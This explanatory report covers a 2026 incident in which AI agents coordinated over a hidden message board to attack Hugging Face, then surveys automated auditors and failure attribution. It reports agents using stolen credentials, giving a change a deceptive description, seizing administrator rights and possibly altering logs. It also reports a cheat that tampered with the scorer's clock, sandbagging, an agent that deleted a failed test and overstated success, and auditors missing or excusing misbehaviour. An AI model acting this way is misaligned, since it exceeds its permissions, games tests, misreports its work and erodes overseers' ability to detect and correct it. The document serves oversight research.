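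Activity was missing mainly because some transcripts broke off early and some agents' machines reset to an earlier state. A reset wiped the agent's recent memory and the matching part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending. A separate estimate, based on the length of the resets, put the loss from them at 3–4% of activity, which fits the tracing result.

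These figures cover only the main board. Agents also left messages elsewhere in the same storage service and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unapproved communication within the storage service, and METR considers this plausible but did not check it carefully. A search for these other channels missed one of them, which the investigators found only when they looked for deleted messages.

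### Whether the records were intact

About 7% of the transcripts had small altered parts, and METR could not exclude subtler alteration.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they could probably have changed or deleted entries before the copy was made. The investigators found only failed attempts at deletion, and agents had little reason to remove messages useful to them. But the investigators had no transcripts from the agents that gained those rights.

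Investigators could have checked their reconstruction against hourly cryptographic fingerprints of the board, had these been stored where the agents couldn't reach them. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* warns that future agents may succeed in rewriting their logs, which could make an incident like this impossible to reconstruct. Keeping copies of the logs where agents can't alter them would reduce that risk.

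### Matching names and times

Agents chose their own names, and any agent could post under any name, so METR did not know at first whether each name belonged to a single agent. With the larger set of transcripts, it could trace virtually any message to the run that produced it, and it found that names were usually consistent, apart from some cases of mistaken identity. The extra transcripts also showed that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, usually that of the coordinator PHASEONE[big]. Until their third visit, the investigators had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

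The investigators never found the transcript of the agent that introduced signed messages. It was missing from the first set of transcripts, and they had no time to look for it in the second.

To establish who copied whom, they also needed the order of events, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. METR looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. It then estimated the times in between. If an agent learned the time t₁ at step s₁ and the time t₂ at step s₂, the estimate for step s is

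t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁)(s − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁).

Suppose an agent sees 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260. The formula puts step 220 at 10:10. If the agent spent 20 minutes of that half-hour waiting for a program to finish at step 201, the true time at step 220 was about 10:23.

The team tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test reveals little about long stretches without any.

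OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. In ten of them an agent had learned the time, and METR's figures were right to within a few seconds. METR had estimated the times of the other ten, and these estimates were right to within a few minutes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, ten chosen at random would still all be good about 6% of the time.

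The times are good enough to show that mailboxes spread over hours, but often not to show which of two agents had an idea first when they acted within minutes of each other. One of the team's searches found an action that appeared to predate the board. The investigators think the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the search had misclassified the action.

### AI agents as analysts

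METR searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping peers or deceiving people. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The analysing agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators could not read them all, and had little time for the results of the search on how agents organised themselves into teams.

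The investigators found several errors. One analysing agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysing agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a misleadingly innocent description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents on the board had approved it.

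Such sympathy affects some findings more than others. The count of signed messages rests on a text search and a mathematical check of each signature, so an analyst's bias could do little to change it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, however, depends on judgements about intent, and a sympathetic analyst could easily overlook cases. METR says that it can't rule out clearer examples of deception than the ones it found.

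The investigators read many passages themselves, but mostly ones that the analysing agents had selected. Checking selected passages can reveal false alarms but is much less likely to reveal omissions. For example, the search for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. To find out how many cases the search had missed, somebody would have had to read a random sample of the passages it did not flag.

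GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed. METR also suggests that reading about so much cooperation between agents might have made the model more likely to collude with them.

A model from another developer would not have been reviewing copies of itself, but its check would have been only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but there was too much text for a person to review.

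### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked to add one of them, which was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, and the agreed period began on 26 June. *Fortune's OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face (2026)* gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which fairly describes what the investigators could study, since nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

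The agreement excluded the agents' earlier message boards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. It also excluded the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, says the public evidence does not rule out that agents set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI, though he doubts that they did. The outside investigation can't settle this because it did not cover those days.

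OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public report, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

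The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it before they arrived, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The team could therefore read what the model had done, but could not test what it would have done without the board or with a task it could solve.

The investigation also fell short of METR's own proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, which it published on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement. According to *The Decoder's After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outsiders should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also see what happens when a model trains without parts of that data. At OpenAI, the team got the interviews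 and nearly complete transcripts for one week.

The investigators say in their report that they took no payment apart from free use of the model. They admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redaction. But they stand by their substantive claims, and they credit OpenAI with answering their questions and sharing more data when they asked.

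This is a reasonable defence of what they did examine. They reported that their first dataset was missing most of the relevant activity, which investigators who wanted to please their host probably would not have done. But readers can't tell which passages the concern about future access affected. The objection about scope also remains, since even an accurate account of one week can't show whether that week was typical.

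### Records that would have answered more

Several questions remained open because the investigators lacked a particular record or kind of access.

| Open question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did many agents stop at the same moment on 12 July? | Logs of when and why each run ended |
| Which agent had an idea first? | An exact time for every action |
| Did entries on the board change before 20 July? | Protected copies or fingerprints |
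| Did other agents' messages cause agents to join the attack? | Reruns of the main model with and without those messages |
| What did agents do after 13 July? | Transcripts from the following week |
| How did the behaviour arise? | Training records, and models trained without parts of the data |

Some of these records are easier to keep than to recreate. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct timestamps for all the actions with the time and computing power available. If it had recorded a timestamp with each action as it happened, the team would not have needed to spend part of six days estimating them.

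There may also be more evidence from before July. According to METR, OpenAI said that rebuilding the storage service on 6 July erased the earlier board, and METR's team saw only one transcript from before then. But according to OpenAI's technical report, staff preserved the old service's storage when they took it offline on 5 July. If those files still contain the earlier messages, investigators could compare the two boards to see which conventions the agents had used before the rebuild.

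Locking away the research model was a sensible way to contain it, but it also removed the best way to test explanations. OpenAI could instead have kept a copy on machines with no outside connection and let investigators run it against a simulated board, changing one message at a time, much as Vaid changed what agents saw in the cheating experiments. The model might have recognised the simulation, so investigators would still have had to treat the results with some caution.

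The team also needed access to the transcripts while writing. After leaving OpenAI, it added the story of KAM1196A, the agent that others pressed to risk its own task. The analysing agent's notes did not make clear whether KAM1196A had gone through with the experiment, and the team could no longer check the transcript. A secure connection during drafting would have let it do so.

### What OpenAI has changed

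After the incident, OpenAI made automated monitoring of models' reasoning compulsory during reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. The company is also improving its security logs. OpenAI's technical report describes a common standard for monitoring accounts, networks and administrative activity across its research systems.

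Serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says it is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well they would detect something unfamiliar.

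Staff had also seen earlier warnings. One team observed message-board activity in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents using the storage service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The new rule on pausing might have prevented that decision, though better detection would not have.

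These changes should help OpenAI notice and stop an incident sooner. They do not address outside access, which OpenAI gave voluntarily in this case. Platformer points out that nothing required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and the United States regulates AI companies only lightly.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. By May, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such an obligation would be effective only if it began as soon as a company discovered an incident and covered the models as well as the logs. OpenAI had restricted its research model by 25 July, four days before the outside investigators began work.

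## How well automated auditors find misbehaviour and its source

The investigators at OpenAI relied on AI analysts but could not tell how many mistakes those analysts made. Researchers can measure an auditor's mistakes by giving it transcripts that people have already labelled. In these tests, current models are fairly good at judging whether an agent misbehaved in a single transcript. When the task is to identify which agent and which step caused a group to fail, the best methods find the right step only about half the time on the standard test.

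### Labelled transcripts

METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. In 103 transcripts, an agent cheated without any prompting. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) was much harder to find. METR therefore generated 1,505 runs by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. A second model then removed mentions of the instruction from Claude's written reasoning.

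People also confirmed that 1,014 runs were innocent. Another 8,229 are probably innocent, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect auditor would flag the mislabelled runs and so appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR therefore tested its auditors only on runs that people had reviewed.

Each auditor was a language model that read a transcript and scored it from 0 to 10 for signs of misbehaviour. Lowering the score needed to flag a run catches more misbehaviour but also flags more runs that contain none. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

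Hiding the agent's reasoning from the auditor reduced the detection of sandbagging, where a deliberately poor answer can look like an honest failure. It made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code, but few runs were available for the reward hacking comparison.

Auditors also missed some obvious cheats. One agent had to make a program faster but instead changed the clock so the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The auditor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and described the agent's work as valid optimisation.

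### The rerun with newer models

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

The improvement on reward hacking may not be due to newer models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 detected about 98% of cases in the rerun. But GPT-5 was also METR's best auditor in the original test, where no auditor caught more than 87%. The two tests may have used different transcripts, since METR released only 7,179 of them. Chance matters too, because an 87% rate measured on 103 cases has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

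Sandbagging detection hardly changed. This half of the test is also the less realistic one, because Claude was following instructions to underperform, and METR warns that such runs are often obvious. An agent that underperformed without being told to might hide it better.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Operators should count refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show whether the transcript contains misbehaviour.

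Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, of risky actions by agents working for real users, which is useful because MALT's agents were all taking tests. They conclude that auditors are not yet suitable where an operator must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The auditors' usefulness for these estimates, however, depends on how rare the misbehaviour is.

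### A thousand bad transcripts in a million

Suppose an operator has a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contain misbehaviour. An auditor that catches 80% of those 1,000 finds 800. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 49,950 of the other 999,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Checking every flagged transcript at ten minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work, and would not find the 200 bad transcripts the auditor missed.

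The same auditor is much more useful when misbehaviour is common.

| Bad transcripts per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 40,000 | 32,000 | 48,000 | 40% |
| 200,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 80% |

The second row may be fairly realistic for coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The third row has the same ratio that OpenTools gives for the rerun, 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

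Misbehaviour may be becoming rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate of misbehaviour would make an auditor's flags less reliable. If the rate fell from 2% to 0.2% of transcripts and the auditor's error rates stayed the same, the share of its flags that were correct would drop from 25% to 3%.

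A second auditor can remove many false alarms. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 640 of the 800 real cases and about 2,500 of the 49,950 false ones, so 20% of the remaining flags are right. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because language models often make the same mistakes. For example, both auditors might wrongly flag a long, messy debugging session.

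### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

An operator may only need to know how much misbehaviour there is, for example to compare two models. If p is the share of bad transcripts, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the auditor flags a share

q = pD + (1 − p)F.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − F) / (D − F).

In the example with 1,000 bad transcripts, the auditor flags 50,750 out of a million, so q is 5.075%. With D = 80% and F = 5%, the formula gives 0.075/75 = 0.1%, which is the true share of bad transcripts.

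But the operator has to know F very precisely. An operator who believes F is 4.9% will estimate that 0.23% of transcripts are bad, more than twice the true figure, and one who believes it is 5.1% will get a negative estimate.

A test on MALT can't provide this precision. A false-positive rate of 5% measured on 1,014 innocent runs has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. When misbehaviour is rare, an error of that size could put the estimate anywhere from −1.7% to 1.8%. If 20% of transcripts were bad, the estimate would fall between 18.6% and 21.4%, which is good enough for most purposes. So Hall and Thompson are right about common misbehaviour, but the estimate is close to worthless for rare misbehaviour.

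More test data would improve the estimate of F only slowly. Measuring F to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 730,000 innocent transcripts. The transcripts would also have to resemble the operator's own, because an auditor that rarely misjudges benchmark tasks may misjudge customer-service conversations more often.

It is cheaper to check a random sample of the flags. If a share v of the flags is right, then

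p = qv / D,

and F is no longer needed. Suppose a person reads 500 of the 50,750 flagged transcripts and finds eight that are bad. Then v is 1.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 3.1%, and p is between roughly 0.04% and 0.2%. This is still imprecise, but it took only about 83 hours of reading. The method does rely on D, and the detection rate for sandbagging comes from staged cases.

### Whether the error rates will last

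Training can improve auditors, but it can also teach them to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors that question a model directly instead of reading its transcripts. When rewarded for how concerning their findings were, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming ones. Rewarding them for identifying a planted behaviour also failed, because they could state conclusions they had not established.

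Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. Half of the training used models with no planted behaviour, and they report that including such models was necessary to keep false positives low. After this training, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure of auditing. This suggests that companies should train and test auditors on many innocent cases, although in ordinary work far more than half of cases would be innocent.

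*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. METR had tried to anticipate this by rewriting its agents' reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages, and auditors did about as well as before. But the rewritten reasoning still contained the evidence in a garbled form. METR's test with hidden reasoning suggests that if agents stopped writing down their intentions at all, detection of sandbagging would decline most.

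### Which agent, and at which step

When a group of agents fails, an auditor also has to find the source. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a test of this, called Who&When, from 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. A program generated most of these systems, each for a particular question, but one, Magentic-One, was carefully built by hand.

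The auditor must find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, a mistake at step t is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

where τ is the original run and τ′ is the run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When in which a team had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table with the correct information. An assistant made the decisive error at step 16, when it misread the table, leaving out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and including *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just below. The wrong answer appeared at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

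Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussion. Zhang and colleagues then tested three simple methods for finding mistakes, mainly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

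Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent at fault (53.5% accuracy). Going step by step was best for finding the step at fault, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. On the generated teams, whose logs have at most ten steps, reading the whole log found the right step only about 13% of the time, while choosing a step at random would be right 19% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

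Agent accuracy is an easier measure than step accuracy. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an auditor can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because agents usually act more than once. The methods were also better at describing many failures together than at explaining individual ones. All three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents was most often at fault. That helps an engineer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't help an investigator explain a single incident.

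### The best methods of 2026

Newer methods first map how information moved through the run. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) use one model to turn the log into a graph of which later steps reused earlier work. Another model starts from a suspicious step and follows the links backwards, moving the blame to an earlier step only if the original log confirms that the error came from there. Deng and colleagues also build a dependency graph, then trace how each suspected error spread and ask which correction would have made the run succeed.

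*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new benchmark, TraceElephant, which has 220 failures and records what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best simple methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, generated teams | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
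| Who&When, hand-built team | Bakish and colleagues | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Some of the progress in naming the exact step may come from better counting. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log, it named the exact step 17.9% of the time but came within one step 46.7% of the time. The full method of Deng and colleagues scored 52.7% and 57.1% on the same two measures, so its lead shrinks from 34.8 points to 10.4 if being one step off counts as correct. Bakish and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 20.6% to 48.4% just by grouping consecutive steps taken by the same agent. The grouping added no evidence, so the model had probably been finding roughly the right place but giving the wrong step number.

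A small error in counting steps hardly matters to an investigator who will read the surrounding steps anyway. The fall from 55.2% on generated teams to 29.3% on the hand-built one is more worrying, because real incidents tend to have long logs.

Fuller records make auditors considerably more accurate. On TraceElephant, removing the agents' inputs and the information about the system's design reduced step accuracy from 30% to 17%. Keeping the full records and letting the auditor rerun the system from a suspected step raised it to 33.3%. The auditor knew the correct answer to the task in these tests. Without the answer, step accuracy was 26.1% on the full records and 27.6% with reruns. Chen and colleagues also judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because its logs contain only what agents wrote.

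### When a label identifies a cause

The highest scores come from Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed, so they know what caused each failure. But an inserted error may be easier to find than a natural one, because the rest of the run was sound. Even the simple method of reading the whole log found the right step 69.7% of the time with GLM-5.2, compared with 17.9% on Who&When.

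In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that an auditor can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it by reading a finished transcript. They want researchers to restore the system to an earlier point, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue. In the film example, an auditor would correct the list at step 16 and see whether the team then answered six.

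An auditor who restores a system from a saved state should check it against the original run, because restored copies can agree with each other and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Without a shared random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of chance events, copies restored from the same state often disagreed with one another. With a shared seed the copies always agreed, but they still differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

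The choice of definition also affects which agent gets the blame. Suppose the film team had included a reviewer whose job was to check the list at step 18. The assistant would still be to blame under Who&When's definition, because it made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the team could have recovered until the reviewer missed the error. Both answers are reasonable, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that auditors should list several plausible causes with a reason for each.

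Some failures have no single decisive step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) objects that correcting one step at a time can't reveal errors that jointly cause a failure. Suppose two agents each put a wrong figure in a report, and either error alone would make it fail. Correcting one figure and leaving the rest of the run unchanged would not save the report, so neither error is decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that later actions also become correct, but their definition then blames only the first agent.

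### Harm that no single agent commits

Both kinds of test rely on the problem being visible somewhere in one agent's actions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which it is not. Forty-five agents screen applicants separately, and their combined approval rate is 8 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. The agents keep separate logs and run different versions of a model, and an analyst can recover only 8,200 of 10,000 decisions.

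Even with complete logs, an auditor who read them one agent at a time would miss the bias. With 10,000 decisions split among 45 agents, each agent makes about 222. If half of its applicants belong to each group and about half get approved, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 13 points between the groups' approval rates, so a gap of 8 looks unremarkable. Across all 45 agents, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 points, so the bias is clear when their decisions are pooled.

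In other cases, each agent's decision depends on the others'. The firms in the simulated markets could divide up the trade without exchanging a message, and an auditor who saw only one firm's output would have found an ordinary business decision. The fault may also lie in the design, and an auditor that has to name an agent will name one even when the protocol is to blame. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 1,600 traces, which found that coordination breakdowns and poor system design did as much harm as individual models' errors.

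Researchers have begun to work on auditing whole groups of agents. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a method for tracing harmful outcomes in autonomous multi-agent systems and tests it with deliberately corrupted records. It also describes earlier attacks on teams of robots, in which one compromised robot could take over the team in as few as three rounds by sending messages to the others. The other robots were only obeying a teammate, so an auditor would need the messages between them to find the source.

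*When Transparency Backfires* (2026) cites another approach, which audits cooperation and self-organisation by encoding agents' interactions and assignments together. The approach improved the group's performance, but this is not evidence that it would catch harmful group behaviour. Riedl's test can show that a group is coordinating, but not whether the coordination is harmful.

Group-level audits still lack a large, reliably labelled collection of harmful and innocent group runs comparable to MALT. Researchers could build one by inserting faults into healthy groups, as Who&When Pro did with single errors. Some of the faults should be in the protocol or spread thinly across many agents, so that naming one agent would be the wrong answer.

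### Auditors that judge their own family

An auditor may also be more lenient towards models from its own developer. In the OpenAI investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol was partly reviewing copies of itself. Hall and Thompson raise this question of self-preference but have only begun to study it.

MALT is poorly suited to testing whether auditors are lenient towards models from their own family, because all of its sandbagging runs came from one Claude model. Auditors based on Claude did rather poorly in METR's test. METR suspects that its prompt did not suit them, but leniency towards a Claude model could produce the same result, and nobody can separate the two explanations with only one sandbagging model.

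A better test would use two developers' models both as auditors and as agents. Suppose auditor A catches 90% of the cheats by B's agents but only 80% of those by its own family. The 10-point gap could come from bias, or the cheats by A's agents may be harder to spot. If auditor B catches 88% of its own family's cheats and 85% of those by A's agents, difficulty may account for 3 points of the gap. The remaining 7 points measure the two auditors' combined leniency towards their own families. The test would have to make the same comparison for false alarms, since an auditor could also be too quick to accuse a rival's agents.

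Until someone runs such a test, an operator can have auditors from two developers read the same transcripts and have a person review any disagreements. This would not reveal cheating that both auditors miss.
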